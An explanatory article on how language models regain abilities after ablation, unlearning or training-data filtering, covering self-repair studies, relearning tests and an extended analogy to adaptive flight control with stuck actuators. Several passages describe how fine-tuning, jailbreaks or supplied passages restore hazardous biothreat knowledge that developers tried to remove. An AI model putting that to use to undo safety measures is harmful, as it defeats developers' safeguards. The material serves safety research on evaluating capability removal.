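# How AI models recover from ablation, unlearning and capability removal

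## Interventions on AI models and the ways models can recover from them

Ablation, unlearning and related methods aim to stop an AI model from doing something by switching off part of it, training it further, or controlling its original training data. Capability removal is the broad name for any such step meant to leave a model unable to perform some task. Safety researchers are mostly concerned with abilities that could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer system. The problem is hardest for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and train further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that nobody can recall such a model after release and that its safeguards are easier to remove.

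Models often regain performance that an intervention removed. Other parts of the network may compensate for a disabled one, a handful of training examples may restore much of a lost skill, or a user may paste the missing information into the prompt. It is hard to understand why this happens without some idea of how these models work.

### What a transformer computes

Most leading AI models are transformers, a type of neural network. A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. A large model has billions of weights, also called parameters. A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every token that could come next. One run from input to output is a forward pass, and the numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. Activations differ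 from one input to the next, while the weights stay the same until someone trains the model again.

Much of the research on the insides of transformers follows the description in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model first turns each token into a long list of numbers. This list starts the residual stream, a running sum that each layer reads from and adds its output to. Each attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from one token's position to another's. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer follows each attention layer and processes every position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final sum into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. It then turns the logits into probabilities and uses them to pick the next token.

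For a single position in the text, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the work of layer *l* as

zₗ = zₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where z is the residual stream, a the output of the attention layer and m the output of the MLP layer. The formula is simple, but a good deal follows from it. Deleting one layer's output takes one term out of the sum and leaves the earlier terms alone. It also changes the input to every later layer, and those layers may then add something different from what they would have added before.

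One prompt in that study is "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and the correct continuation is "baseball". An attention head might carry information from the player's name to the end of the prompt, where it raises the logit for "baseball". Other heads and MLP layers also raise or lower the same logit.

Training sets the model's weights. The model predicts the next token in a piece of text, and the loss measures how wrong the prediction was. It is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Gradient descent calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Each update is a training step. Developers first pretrain the model for weeks or months on an enormous collection of text, then fine-tune it on smaller, chosen datasets, for instance to make it follow instructions.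 Both phases use much the same procedure, which does not protect changes made in an earlier phase. If restoring a removed ability lowers the loss on the new data, training will tend to restore it.

### Four interventions and their uses

Ablation means replacing the output of one part of the network with zero, an average, or its value on another input. To ablate the imagined baseball head, a researcher could replace its output with its output on a sentence about a pianist. If the logit for "baseball" drops, the head was helping the model predict that word. Researchers mainly use ablation to find out which parts of a model produce which behaviour. Elhage and colleagues hoped this sort of reverse engineering would help explain existing safety problems and anticipate new ones. Ablation can also disable a part that contributes to unwanted output.

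Unlearning changes the weights. Suppose a model has learned from biology papers that could help someone build a weapon. The developer puts those papers in a forget set and ordinary text in a retain set, then trains the model further so that it does badly on the forget set and as well as before on the retain set. Algorithms differ in how they do this. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) explains that training a model to refuse leaves the dangerous knowledge in the weights, where a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the refusal) can still reach it. Once the knowledge is gone from the weights, a jailbreak cannot extract it. Unlearning would also be useful when a developer discovers a dangerous ability only after training, a case that *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026) considers.

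Fine-tuning can also add a behaviour. Developers install refusals by training a model on harmful requests paired with replies that decline them. They might install an edited fact by training the model until it completes the Honus Wagner sentence with "basketball". Refusal training is a standard safeguard. Using edits to overwrite hazardous facts with false ones is more speculative. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried something like this at scale by mixing deliberately wrong biology documents into a late stage of training. They found no compelling evidence that this added any benefit beyond leaving the real documents out.

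Their main experiment excluded data from pretraining. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after dropping every document that contained two or more terms from a list of biothreat vocabulary, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The aim is to prevent the capability from ever forming. This matters most for models that a developer plans to release openly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes curating the training data as a state-of-the-art way to keep models benign after other people have modified them. The drawback is that the developer has to know what to exclude before the most expensive phase of training begins, and filtering does nothing for a model that already exists.

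### Where recovery happens

The fastest form of recovery happens in the activations during a single forward pass, without any change to the weights. When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer in a language model with 7 billion parameters, a later attention layer often contributed more to the right answer than it had in the intact model. Some late MLP layers, which normally reduce the leading answer's logit, also reduced it less. In the middle of the network, where the effect was strongest, these changes together made up for roughly 70% of the lost logit. Researchers call this self-repair. It requires some remaining part of the network to be able to do the ablated part's work. Control theorists have defined this condition precisely for machines such as aircraft.

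Recovery through further training is slower and lasts longer, because it changes the weights themselves. An attacker may fine-tune an open-weight model to restore what its developer removed, but recovery can also be unintentional. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on encyclopedia text unrelated to biothreats, and this quickly weakened a safeguard that other developers had proposed for suppressing biothreat knowledge after pretraining. The models pretrained on filtered data did not regain that knowledge after the same fine-tuning.

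Those filtered models answered well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt. The passage doesn't restore anything in the network's weights or wiring, and the model would still fail the same question without it. For someone who wants the answer, though, the difference may not matter much, particularly if the model can search the web. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested held up when they both fine-tuned a model and supplied the relevant passage.

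The results above can be explained without assuming that a model notices the damage and wants its abilities back, though words like "adapt", "repair" and "recover" can suggest this. In a forward pass, later layers apply the same fixed arithmetic to a changed input. Under further training, gradient descent lowers whatever loss the person running it has chosen. When a passage in the prompt restores an ability, the user has supplied what was missing.

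It is unclear why a network should be capable of self-repair, since nobody ablates it in normal use. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and favours networks that can cope without them, is not a necessary cause. They conjectured that gradient descent might occasionally break a component by accident, which would favour networks that tolerate such breaks. Whether or not this is right, the explanation lies in how training shapes weights, and it gives no reason to attribute a purpose to the model.

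### Why a low score settles little

Suppose a model answers 70% of the questions correctly on a four-choice test of hazardous biology. After unlearning, it scores 27%, where guessing would give 25%. On a test of 1,000 questions, a two-point difference is within ordinary sampling noise, so the model's performance looks like guessing. A researcher then trains it briefly on related material, and its score rises to 65%, recovering 38 of the 43 lost points.

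The 27% measures only the model's output on one test in one format. It could equally mean that the knowledge is gone, that the knowledge is intact but some late change keeps it from reaching the answer, or that damage has left the model unable to handle multiple-choice questions at all. Proud and Fram found that models that refused direct questions could often still pick out the true answer when asked to say yes or no to a list of candidates. Researchers therefore need to ask more than one kind of question even to claim that the output shows no knowledge.

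Chance-level accuracy is also an imperfect baseline for ignorance. On WMDP-Bio, a widely used four-choice test, O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. A model that knew no biology but had picked up that habit would score far above the 25% expected from random guessing, so an unlearned model that scores 27% might be doing worse than a model that never learned biology.

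Whether the capability is still present is a separate question, and Deeb and Roger strictly define its absence. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning really removes that fact, the resulting weights should not differ in any predictable way from those of a model trained on text from a world where the founding year was 1949 and then put through the same unlearning procedure. Formally, the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the correct answer is zero. Nobody can check this directly for a large model. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) uses a related standard, equivalence to a model retrained without the forget set, and concludes that no existing method reliably meets it.

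How easily the capability can be restored is a separate question, usually answered by measuring the training steps, data or compute needed to bring performance back to a stated level. The jump from 27% to 65% is evidence that the knowledge survived only if the same brief training would do much less for a model that never had it. If such a model went from 25% to 31% on the same material, the unlearned model must have kept something that helped it. If it went to 64%, the training material alone could explain the unlearned model's improvement. Quick recovery can therefore mean only that the capability is easy to teach. In principle, a capability can also be present but hard to bring out, and some defences against fine-tuning try to achieve this.

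Deeb and Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts and tested them on others that could not be inferred from the first group. For knowledge from pretraining, this restored at least 88% of the original accuracy with every unlearning method they tried, as long as the unlearning had done little damage to other abilities. This strongly suggests that the facts were still in the weights.

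A model can stop giving facts in its answers while still storing them. *Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) demonstrates this most clearly, using models whose contents were known in advance. Kaleem taught two small language models the birth cities of invented people. One version of each model kept the facts, and another never learned the facts about 48 of the people. A third learned everything and then went through unlearning with its lower layers frozen, so that the facts had to remain in those layers. The answers of the unlearned version and the version that had never learned the facts were nearly indistinguishable, scoring 0.51 to 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 means no difference. Tests that looked inside the model or retrained it separated the two versions, with scores from 0.65 to 1.00. These tests included a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to read the city off the activations.

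Kaleem then applied the same tests to models that had gone through standard unlearning methods, and the results conflicted. Probes recovered about as little from these models as from a model that had never learned the facts. But after retraining on half of the forgotten people, the unlearned models improved more on the other half than a never-taught model did, though for one method the gap was modest. They also gave the correct city a much lower probability than a never-taught model did. This is a sign of suppression, because a model with no information about a person has no basis for ranking the true city last.

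Both models had fewer than 600 million parameters and the facts were artificial, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger systems. But because the tests disagreed, a probe that finds no trace of the knowledge does not show that relearning will be slow. When a test does find internal traces, they are still informative. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) reports that, within each unlearning method it examined, models with more internal access to the forgotten knowledge recovered more of it under attack.

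The effort needed to recover a capability is perhaps the most practical of these measures for an open-weight model. Proud and Fram point out that an attacker with enough computing power can always train a new model from scratch, so no change to the weights makes recovery impossible. A developer can only hope to make recovery harder, ideally almost as hard as learning the material for the first time.

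## What control theory proves about compensating for failed parts

A language model can offset a disabled part only if some remaining part can do the same work. Control engineers face a similar problem when an aircraft's rudder jams and the controls that still move have to replace it. They have proved when full compensation is possible for such machines, but the proofs depend on conditions that real machines only sometimes meet.

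### Feedback and adaptation

Engineers use the word "plant" for the machine they want to control. A controller takes measurements from the plant and sends commands to the plant's actuators, such as rudders, valves and engines. In feedback control, the commands depend on the gap between measured and desired behaviour. A car's cruise control opens the throttle when the speed drops below the set value. It reacts to a hill and a headwind in the same way because both slow the car.

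A fixed controller always turns the same measurement into the same command, while an adaptive controller changes its own settings, or parameters, as it runs. In the best-known version, the designer specifies a reference model, a set of equations for how the plant should respond. A computer runs this model alongside the real plant, and the controller uses the difference between their outputs, called the error signal, to adjust its parameters.

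The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby completed an early self-adjusting machine, the homeostat, in 1948. Haug (2016), in *The Thinking Machine*, describes four identical units wired together, each with a vane dipping into a trough of water. A vane that was off centre sent current to the other units, which moved their vanes. If the vanes did not settle, the machine stepped through feedback settings drawn from a table of random numbers until one brought them back to rest. This let it recover from rewiring. After Ashby reversed a connection in one run, three settings failed and the fourth restored stability. Haug points out that random changes produced behaviour that only looked purposeful. Modern adaptive controllers instead use the error to calculate which way to move each setting.

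### The stuck-actuator problem

On July 19, 1989, the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart, and the debris cut all the hydraulic lines that powered the aircraft's control surfaces. The pilots steered by varying the thrust of the two wing engines. They reached the runway at Sioux City, but the aircraft broke up on landing and many people aboard died. *Adaptive Failure Compensation for Aircraft Flight Control Using Engine Differentials* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2005) cites the accident as evidence that some usable control can remain even after severe failures.

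Tao and Joshi (2008), in *Direct Adaptive Control of Systems with Actuator Failures*, state the general problem. They start from a linear plant,

x′ = Ax + Bu

where x lists the quantities that describe the plant's motion (for an aircraft, its speeds, angles and rates of turn) and x′ is their rate of change. The list u holds the positions of the m actuators. The matrix A describes how the plant moves by itself, and B describes how the actuators push on it, with one column for each actuator.

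At some moment an actuator sticks at a fixed position and stops responding to commands. The designer does not know in advance which one will stick, when, or at what position. Let v be the commands, ū the stuck positions, and σ a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every failed actuator and a 0 for every working one. Then u = v + σ(ū − v), and the plant becomes

x′ = Ax + B(I − σ)v + Bσū

where I is the identity matrix. B(I − σ) is just B with the failed actuators' columns set to zero. The last term is the constant push from whatever is stuck. A rudder jammed at an angle therefore causes two problems, because the controller can no longer use it and it keeps turning the aircraft.

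With six actuators there are 63 possible failure patterns, counting the case where none fail and excluding the case where all fail. The designer chooses which of these patterns the controller has to handle.

### When the remaining actuators are enough

Tao and Joshi require that, for every chosen pattern,

rank[B(I − σ)] = rank[B]

The rank of B is the number of independent directions in which the actuators can push the plant. The condition means that the working actuators together can still produce every push the full set could.

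A plant with one quantity to control and two actuators might have B = [1 2], so that the total push is u₁ + 2u₂. B(I − σ) is [0 2] if actuator 1 fails and [1 0] if actuator 2 fails. All three matrices have rank 1, so the plant can lose either actuator. If the required push is 10 and actuator 1 sticks at 3, actuator 2 can move to 3.5, since 3 + 2 × 3.5 = 10.

Now let B be the 2×2 identity matrix, so that each of two quantities has its own actuator. If actuator 1 fails, the top row of B(I − σ) contains only zeros and the rank falls from 2 to 1. Actuator 2 cannot directly replace the lost push on the first quantity. It might still influence that quantity indirectly through the plant's own motion, described by A, but this is too weak for the guarantee. This plant has two actuators, like the plant with B = [1 2], but neither is a spare.

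Actuators of different kinds can also substitute for one another. Liu and colleagues model a large transport aircraft with an elevator, a rudder, two ailerons and two separately adjustable engines. With their values for B, these six actuators push in five independent directions. The engines and ailerons together can reproduce any push from the rudder, so all five directions remain if the rudder is lost. The guarantee would not cover losing the elevator, because only four directions would remain.

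Following a reference model takes more than redundancy. Tao and Joshi write the model as

xₘ′ = Aₘxₘ + Bₘr

where r is the input, such as a pilot's instruction, and Aₘ is stable, so that disturbances die away. Their matching condition requires that some gain matrix K satisfies Aₘ = A + BK and that, for each failure pattern, some invertible matrix κ satisfies B(I − σ)κ = Bₘ. In other words, there must be settings that would make the damaged plant behave exactly like the model. Nobody has to know what the settings are.

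For example, let the plant be x′ = x + u₁ + 2u₂, which runs away from zero if left alone, and let the target be xₘ′ = −3xₘ, which returns to zero. If actuator 1 sticks at 3, the command v₂ = −2x − 1.5 gives

x′ = x + 3 + 2(−2x − 1.5) = −3x

So suitable settings exist, namely −2 and −1.5. An adaptive controller has to produce the right behaviour without anyone supplying them.

Tao and Joshi acknowledge that the matching condition may be hard to satisfy for a real aircraft, where A and B are uncertain and can change over time. They list the size of violation the method can tolerate as an open problem.

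#### Surviving all but one failure

Suppose a designer wants the plant to survive any combination of failures that leaves one actuator working. With one column left, B(I − σ) has rank 1, so the rank condition requires B to have rank 1 too. Every column of B must then be a multiple of a single vector. The actuators can differ in strength, and some may push the opposite way for the same command, but they must all act along one line, and the columns of Bₘ must lie along it too. Tao and Joshi take this result from *Adaptive Control of Systems with Actuator Failures* (2004), a book by Tao, Chen and colleagues.

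Several segments of one rudder would fit this description, but a whole aircraft would not, because it has to be controllable in more than one direction. Tao and Joshi therefore also consider actuators divided into groups, such as four engines and three rudder segments, with at least one actuator in each group still working.

The requirement for parallel columns applies to their state-tracking design, which makes every quantity in x follow the model. Often only a few outputs matter. To make M outputs follow a reference, their output-tracking design needs at least M working actuators, which need not push in parallel. It also needs conditions on the motion inside the plant that does not show up in the outputs. Without these conditions, the outputs could follow the reference while other quantities in the plant grew without limit. Uncoordinated spare actuators can add to this danger, so the design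 gives similar actuators commands in fixed proportions.

### Why the error vanishes without fault detection

The controller in the state-tracking design computes its commands as

v = K̂x + κ̂r + θ̂

where the hats mark settings that change over time. K̂ sets the response to the plant's state and κ̂ the response to the pilot's input. The constant θ̂ can cancel the push from a stuck actuator. With e = x − xₘ as the error, the settings change at the rates

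K̂′ = −SᵀBₘᵀPexᵀ

κ̂′ = −SᵀBₘᵀPerᵀ

θ̂′ = −SᵀBₘᵀPe

The designer calculates the matrix P from the reference model. S encodes what the method must know in advance about the actuators, chiefly which way each one pushes. Each setting changes at a rate equal to the error multiplied by the signal that the setting acts on, so the settings stop changing when the error is zero.

By Tao and Joshi's theorem, every signal in the system stays bounded and the error tends to zero under the conditions above. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is never negative and decreases as the system moves, much like the energy of a swinging pendulum with friction.

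The one-dimensional example shows how this works. Actuator 1 has stuck at 3, and actuator 2 receives the command v₂ = k̂x + θ̂. Write k̃ and θ̃ for the distances of the two settings from their ideal values, so that k̃ = k̂ + 2 and θ̃ = θ̂ + 1.5. Substituting these into the plant's equation gives

e′ = −3e + 2(k̃x + θ̃)

Let the settings change at the rates k̂′ = −ex and θ̂′ = −e, which have the same form as the general rules. Now define

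V = ½e² + k̃² + θ̃²

This combines the tracking error with the errors in the settings. Its rate of change is

V′ = −3e² + 2e(k̃x + θ̃) − 2e(k̃x + θ̃) = −3e²

The wrong settings contribute the positive term, and the adaptation rule is designed to contribute an equal negative one that cancels it. With only the remaining term left, V decreases whenever the error e is not zero. V starts at a finite value and cannot go below zero, so the total of e² over all future time is finite. Because the signals are bounded, the error also cannot keep making sudden jumps, so it must go to zero.

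A new failure changes the ideal settings, so V jumps. But this model has finitely many actuators, and each fails at most once. After the last failure V only falls, so the proof still holds.

The controller never needs to detect a fault. The stuck position 3 and the ideal settings −2 and −1.5 appear in V, which is used only in the proof. The adaptation rule uses only the measured state and the error. Liu and colleagues stress that their version also needs no fault detection and runs the same controller before and after a failure. The rule does depend on which direction actuator 2 pushes. If a positive command pushed x down instead of up, the rule would move the settings the wrong way.

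Liu and colleagues proved a similar theorem for returning an aircraft to steady flight, a task that needs the rank condition but no separate reference model. They then simulated a rudder that jammed after 10 seconds. The aircraft's heading never returned to its proper value with a fixed controller, but the adaptive controller returned all nine quantities in the model to their proper values. The aircraft also recovered when adaptation began only 50 seconds after the failure.

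Partial damage is easier to handle. Ice or the loss of part of a wing flap may weaken an actuator without jamming it. Tao and Joshi show that their state-tracking analysis still holds for any constant, partial loss of strength.

The theorem guarantees that the error eventually vanishes, but not how quickly, so an aircraft could hit the ground first. In simulations of simplified models of several aircraft, including the Boeing 737 and the F-18, the error shrank quickly after a failure. This is encouraging evidence about those models, but it doesn't establish a general bound.

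### Limits on what an actuator can supply

The rank condition depends only on the directions in which the actuators can push, because the mathematics treats each actuator as able to push as hard as the controller commands.

Suppose two identical actuators each supply 5 of a required total of 10, and one sticks at 0. Then x falls below xₘ and the error becomes negative, so the adaptation rule raises the other actuator's command. The total returns to 10 if that actuator can supply all of it. If it can supply at most 8, a shortfall of 2 remains and the error never vanishes, so the rule keeps raising a command that the actuator cannot carry out. B is [1 1] and the rank condition holds in both cases.

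Engineers call this saturation. Real actuators are limited in speed as well as range, and Tao and Joshi list both limits among the problems their theory had not yet fully addressed. The position where an actuator sticks also matters. If the stuck actuator had stopped at −3, the other would have needed to supply 13.

Other designs build the limits in from the start. Demir, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *An integrated interpretable control effectiveness learning and nonlinear control allocation methodology*, simulated a fighter aircraft that uses seven control surfaces to control three rotations. Their method predicts how the aircraft will respond to possible commands and searches the permitted range for a good combination. When the rudder jammed 1.5 seconds into a manoeuvre, the aircraft's measured acceleration began to depart from the prediction. Once the gap passed a threshold, the method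 started updating its model. After a short disturbance the aircraft followed its commands again, with the healthy surfaces moving more than before.

In Tao and Joshi's approach, any error changes the settings. Demir and colleagues instead use a threshold to stop the model from drifting during normal flight. Their evidence comes from simulations, and they do not prove that recovery always follows. No method can get more force from the remaining control surfaces than they can physically supply.

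### Correct behaviour with incorrect settings

An adaptive controller can reach zero error without finding the ideal settings. In the proof, V falls only while there is an error, so it can stop falling while k̃ and θ̃ are still far from zero.

Suppose the command is k̂x + θ̂, the ideal settings are k̂ = 1 and θ̂ = 8, and the plant is holding steady at x = 2. The correct command is 10, but k̂ = 5 with θ̂ = 0 also gives 10, and so does k̂ = 0 with θ̂ = 10. All three controllers have zero error, and adaptation has stopped in all of them. If the plant then has to move to x = 4, they give 12, 20 and 10, and only the ideal controller's 12 is correct.

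What was missing is variety in the signals. *Memory-Based Data-Driven MRAC Architecture Ensuring Parameter Convergence* (2016) gives the classical result that the tracking error tends to zero regardless, but that the settings are only guaranteed to reach their true values under persistent excitation. A signal w(t) is persistently exciting if there are positive numbers T and δ such that, for every starting time t,

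∫ w(τ)w(τ)ᵀ dτ ≥ δI, integrated from t to t + T

Roughly, the signal has to vary enough in every direction within every window of length T. In the example, w is the pair (x, 1), which stays at (2, 1). Raising k̂ by 1 and lowering θ̂ by 2 leaves the command unchanged, so the old and new settings are indistinguishable at x = 2, however long the system stays there. Moving repeatedly between x = 2 and x = 4 would make it possible to distinguish them.

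A standard rule of thumb is that the reference input should contain half as many different frequencies as the plant has unknown parameters. Designers usually get this variety by choosing a suitable reference input, according to *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021). *Exponentially stable adaptive control. Part I. Time-invariant plants* (2022) explains that with persistent excitation, the tracking error and the parameter errors both shrink exponentially. The drawback is that the plant has to keep moving so that its parameters can be identified, which is undesirable in a passenger aircraft.

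Some newer methods do not require persistent excitation. The 2022 paper develops an adaptation law that gives exponential convergence under finite excitation, meaning that the signal has to vary enough during only one stretch of time. *Data-Driven Robust Model Reference Adaptive Control with Parameter Convergence* (2026) likewise relies on a condition that implies finite but not persistent excitation.

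With redundant actuators, there may also be no single set of true values to find. Take the healthy plant x′ = x + u₁ + 2u₂ again, with u₁ = k₁x and u₂ = k₂x. Any settings with k₁ + 2k₂ = −4 produce the target x′ = −3x, so either actuator could provide all the control, or they could share it. These choices give the same motion for every input, so observing x can never distinguish between them, but they can lead to very different behavior if actuator 2 jams. Tao and Joshi note the same lack of uniqueness in their designs, even for a known failure pattern.

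### Faults that feedback hides

When a system compensates well for a fault, the fault becomes hard to see, which engineers call masking. Sconyers, Lee and colleagues (2013) demonstrated this in *Diagnosis of Fault Modes Masked by Control Loops* with a simulated hovercraft that had to pass through five points. They recorded the thrust commands from a run with no fault, then cut the left motor's thrust by 20% and replayed the same commands without feedback. The hovercraft missed its targets, and something was clearly wrong by the time it had passed the second point. With the same fault and feedback turned on, it followed the points, so its route alone gave little sign of the fault.

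Masking also conceals a loss of safety margin. If each of the two actuators sharing a load of 10 can supply up to 12, they have 14 units to spare while both work. After one sticks at 0, the other supplies 10 and has only 2 to spare. The output is 10 in both cases, so it doesn't reveal the loss. An extra demand of 3, which the healthy plant would have met easily, now produces an error.

The fault is still visible in the effort. The working actuator has gone from 5 to 10, and the sum of the squared actuator positions has doubled from 50 to 100. Baldo, Tamssaouet and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Model Drift in Feedback-Controlled Systems via Efficacy and Efficiency Metrics*, turn this into a method of detection. They divide time into windows and compute two numbers for each. Control energy is the squared command added up over the window,

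Eᵤ = ∫ u² dt

and Jₑ is a similar total for the size of the tracking error. They then fit a line that predicts Jₑ from Eᵤ, using data from a healthy system. In their simulation this line explained about 92% of the variation in Jₑ. During operation, they subtract the prediction from the measured Jₑ. A gap that soon closes suggests a passing disturbance such as a gust of wind. One that persists suggests that the plant itself has changed.

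To test the idea, Baldo and colleagues added a slowly growing drift to the simulated plant's measured output. In one run the drift reached 10, more than five times the largest value the plant was supposed to follow. The tracking error barely changed, but the controller's commands grew steadily as it counteracted the drift. In another run, a statistical test on the gaps took about 40 seconds to detect a much smaller drift. It detected a larger drift promptly.

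They also had to keep the plant moving. In a steady state, all the measurements would have clustered around one point, leaving no line to fit. So they changed the reference signal at random many times a second to provide persistent excitation. The method has been shown only on a simple linear simulation, and it needs a record of healthy operation for comparison, which an engineer who first sees the system after the damage does not have.

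Active fault diagnosis adds a test signal and checks the response. In the example with two actuators, an engineer could raise one command by 1 and lower the other by 1. If both actuators work, the changes cancel and the total stays at 10. If the actuator that should have risen is stuck, the total falls to 9 until the controller corrects it, whereas it rises to 11 if the other is stuck. The test finds a failure that the zero error had hidden and identifies which actuator has failed.

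Baldo and colleagues describe several such methods. One adds a small oscillation to the commands of suspect actuators on a drone. Another computes small changes to a quadrotor's commands that steer it into conditions where an intermittent fault would show up. A more drastic method temporarily alters the controller so that a faulty system, but not a healthy one, becomes unstable, which makes the fault quick to detect. Baldo and colleagues consider such tests promising but risky during normal operation, because the added disturbance can endanger the system's stability.

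## How later layers offset an ablation within a single forward pass

Compensation that masks a fault is easier to catch in a language model than in an aircraft. An aircraft engineer sees only what the sensors measure, while a researcher can read every number in the model's forward pass, disable any part and run the same prompt again. The researcher can then compare what that part was contributing with what the output lost.

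### Measuring self-repair

McGrath and colleagues define the two quantities with notation from causal inference. Let u be the prompt, Y the logit of the token of interest, and Z a component such as an attention head or an MLP layer. The ablation changes Z from its normal value on this prompt to some other value z′. Writing do(Z = z′) means that the researcher forces Z to z′ and lets the model calculate everything else as usual. The total effect is

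TE = Y(u | do(Z = z′)) − Y(u)

For the direct effect, the researcher also resets all the other components, written M, to the values m(u) they had in the intact run:

DE = Y(u | do(Z = z′, M = m(u))) − Y(u)

Later layers can react to the ablation in the first case and not in the second.

The direct effect is easy to calculate from the residual stream. A token's logit is r·w/S, where r is the final residual stream, w is the list of weights the model uses to score that token, and S is a normalisation factor proportional to the size of r. Since r is a sum, a component that adds c to the stream contributes c·w/S to the logit. Only outputs at the last position in the prompt enter this sum, so a head that works at an earlier position can matter a great deal and still have no direct effect.

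McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation removes a layer's contribution and may also spoil the input to later layers.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turn the gap into a measure:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

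Here Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's own contribution. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablation reduces this to about zero, so ΔDE is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so changes elsewhere in the network made up 0.3 of the missing 0.5. If the logit fell by 0.8 instead, self-repair would be −0.3. Rushing and Nanda treat that case as breakage, where later components do worse because of the ablation.

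### What to put in place of the missing output

A transformer has no neutral value for an absent component, so the result of an ablation can depend on whether the researcher replaces the component's output with zeros (zero ablation), its average (mean ablation) or its output on another input (resample ablation). *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes replacing it with a constant chosen to minimize the model's loss.

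Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling remove different things. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, and mean ablation removes only the variation. Suppose one number in a head's output averages 4 and is 6 on the current prompt. Zero ablation lowers it by 6, mean ablation lowers it by 2, and resampling from a prompt where it was 3 lowers it by 3.

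How much the replacement value matters depends on the experiment. When *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) removed the components that supported a prediction, all three common replacement values gave results within seven percentage points of each other. When it instead kept those components and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros and in 3% with resampled values. Zeros looked better because they also deleted the contributions that had opposed the prediction. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) likewise treats zero and mean ablation as different doses of one change.

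Resampling keeps the replacement within the range of values the component actually produces, but it is noisy. Individual replacements gave quite different results, so McGrath and colleagues averaged over replacements from 15 other prompts.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues tested Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model from Google DeepMind, on 1,209 factual prompts like the Honus Wagner one. They ablated each attention layer and each MLP layer in turn and measured every other layer's direct effect before and after the ablation.

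"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" (McGrath et al., 2023) found that when one attention layer is ablated, a later one can partly compensate. When attention layer 18 was ablated, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more and the other attention layers barely changed. The effect is named after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off, though the paper acknowledges that the myth overstates it, because sometimes only one head grows in importance and on average the output still gets worse.

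To measure the whole response, they added up the changes in direct effect across all later layers and compared the total with the direct effect of the ablated layer. The relationship was tightest at layer 23, where compensation explained 92% of the variance. That figure measures how well the size of the contribution removed predicted the size of the response, not how much of the loss later layers restored. The amount restored depends on the slope of the fitted line, which was below one for every layer after the thirteenth. With the roughly 70% recovery seen in the middle layers, removing a layer that had contributed 2 logits would lower the output by about 0.6 logits.

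Compensation was weak after ablating layers near either end of the network. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, so there was little direct contribution to replace. The last layers had few layers after them that could compensate.

Two toy functions show how an ablation can leave the output unchanged. Let a component pass on its input, so that x = u, and let the output be

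y = x + f(x, u)

where f stands for the later layers. In the first case, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure, f = −x. The output is u − u = 0 in the intact system and 0 − 0 = 0 after an ablation that sets x to 0. In the second case, self-repair, f is 0 as long as x = u and becomes u otherwise. The output is u + 0 = u before the ablation and 0 + u = u after it. The direct effect is −u in both cases and the total effect is zero, so those two numbers cannot distinguish them.

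Later layers can offset an ablation in two ways, and the difference matters a great deal to someone trying to disable a capability. In the first, the later layers had been cancelling the ablated component's output, so removing it leaves them nothing to cancel, and they have no other way to produce its effect. In the second, the later layers can produce the same effect themselves. McGrath and colleagues found both patterns in Chinchilla, the first in late MLP layers and the second mostly in attention layers.

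### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing an entire attention layer is a large change, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text, so Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models using text from The Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and code. They used a million tokens for the Pythia models and the two smaller GPT-2 models, and fewer for the others. Most heads matter on only a few tokens, so for many measurements they kept only the 2% of tokens on which the head had the highest direct effect.

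Many heads in the later layers of these models showed self-repair. It was partial on average, leaving a small but noticeable loss, and varied widely between tokens, even for the same head. The rest of the network made up almost none of the loss on some tokens and more than all of it on others, where the model gave the correct token a higher logit with the head ablated than without. For one head in Pythia-410M with substantial direct effects, the size of the direct effect was almost useless for predicting the loss from ablation.

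Rushing and Nanda think ablation is still good enough for sorting components into important and unimportant. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even if self-repair hides much of their effect. Components near the borderline are easier to misjudge.

Attention heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B also showed self-repair. This was especially odd because the attention heads and the MLP in each layer of that model process the same input in parallel, so no attention or MLP layer comes after the heads in the last layer.

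### Another attention layer contributes more

The takeover by attention layer 20 in Chinchilla is the mechanism closest to a backup in the everyday sense, and the best-known example of a backup is the set of backup name-mover heads in GPT-2 Small. The layer 20 takeover was most important when McGrath and colleagues ablated early layers. For ablations around layer 22, the MLP response was already the better predictor, and at layer 23 nearly all of the response came from MLP layers. The 92% figure for that layer therefore mostly reflects MLP layers erasing less, and very little of it reflects one attention layer standing in for another.

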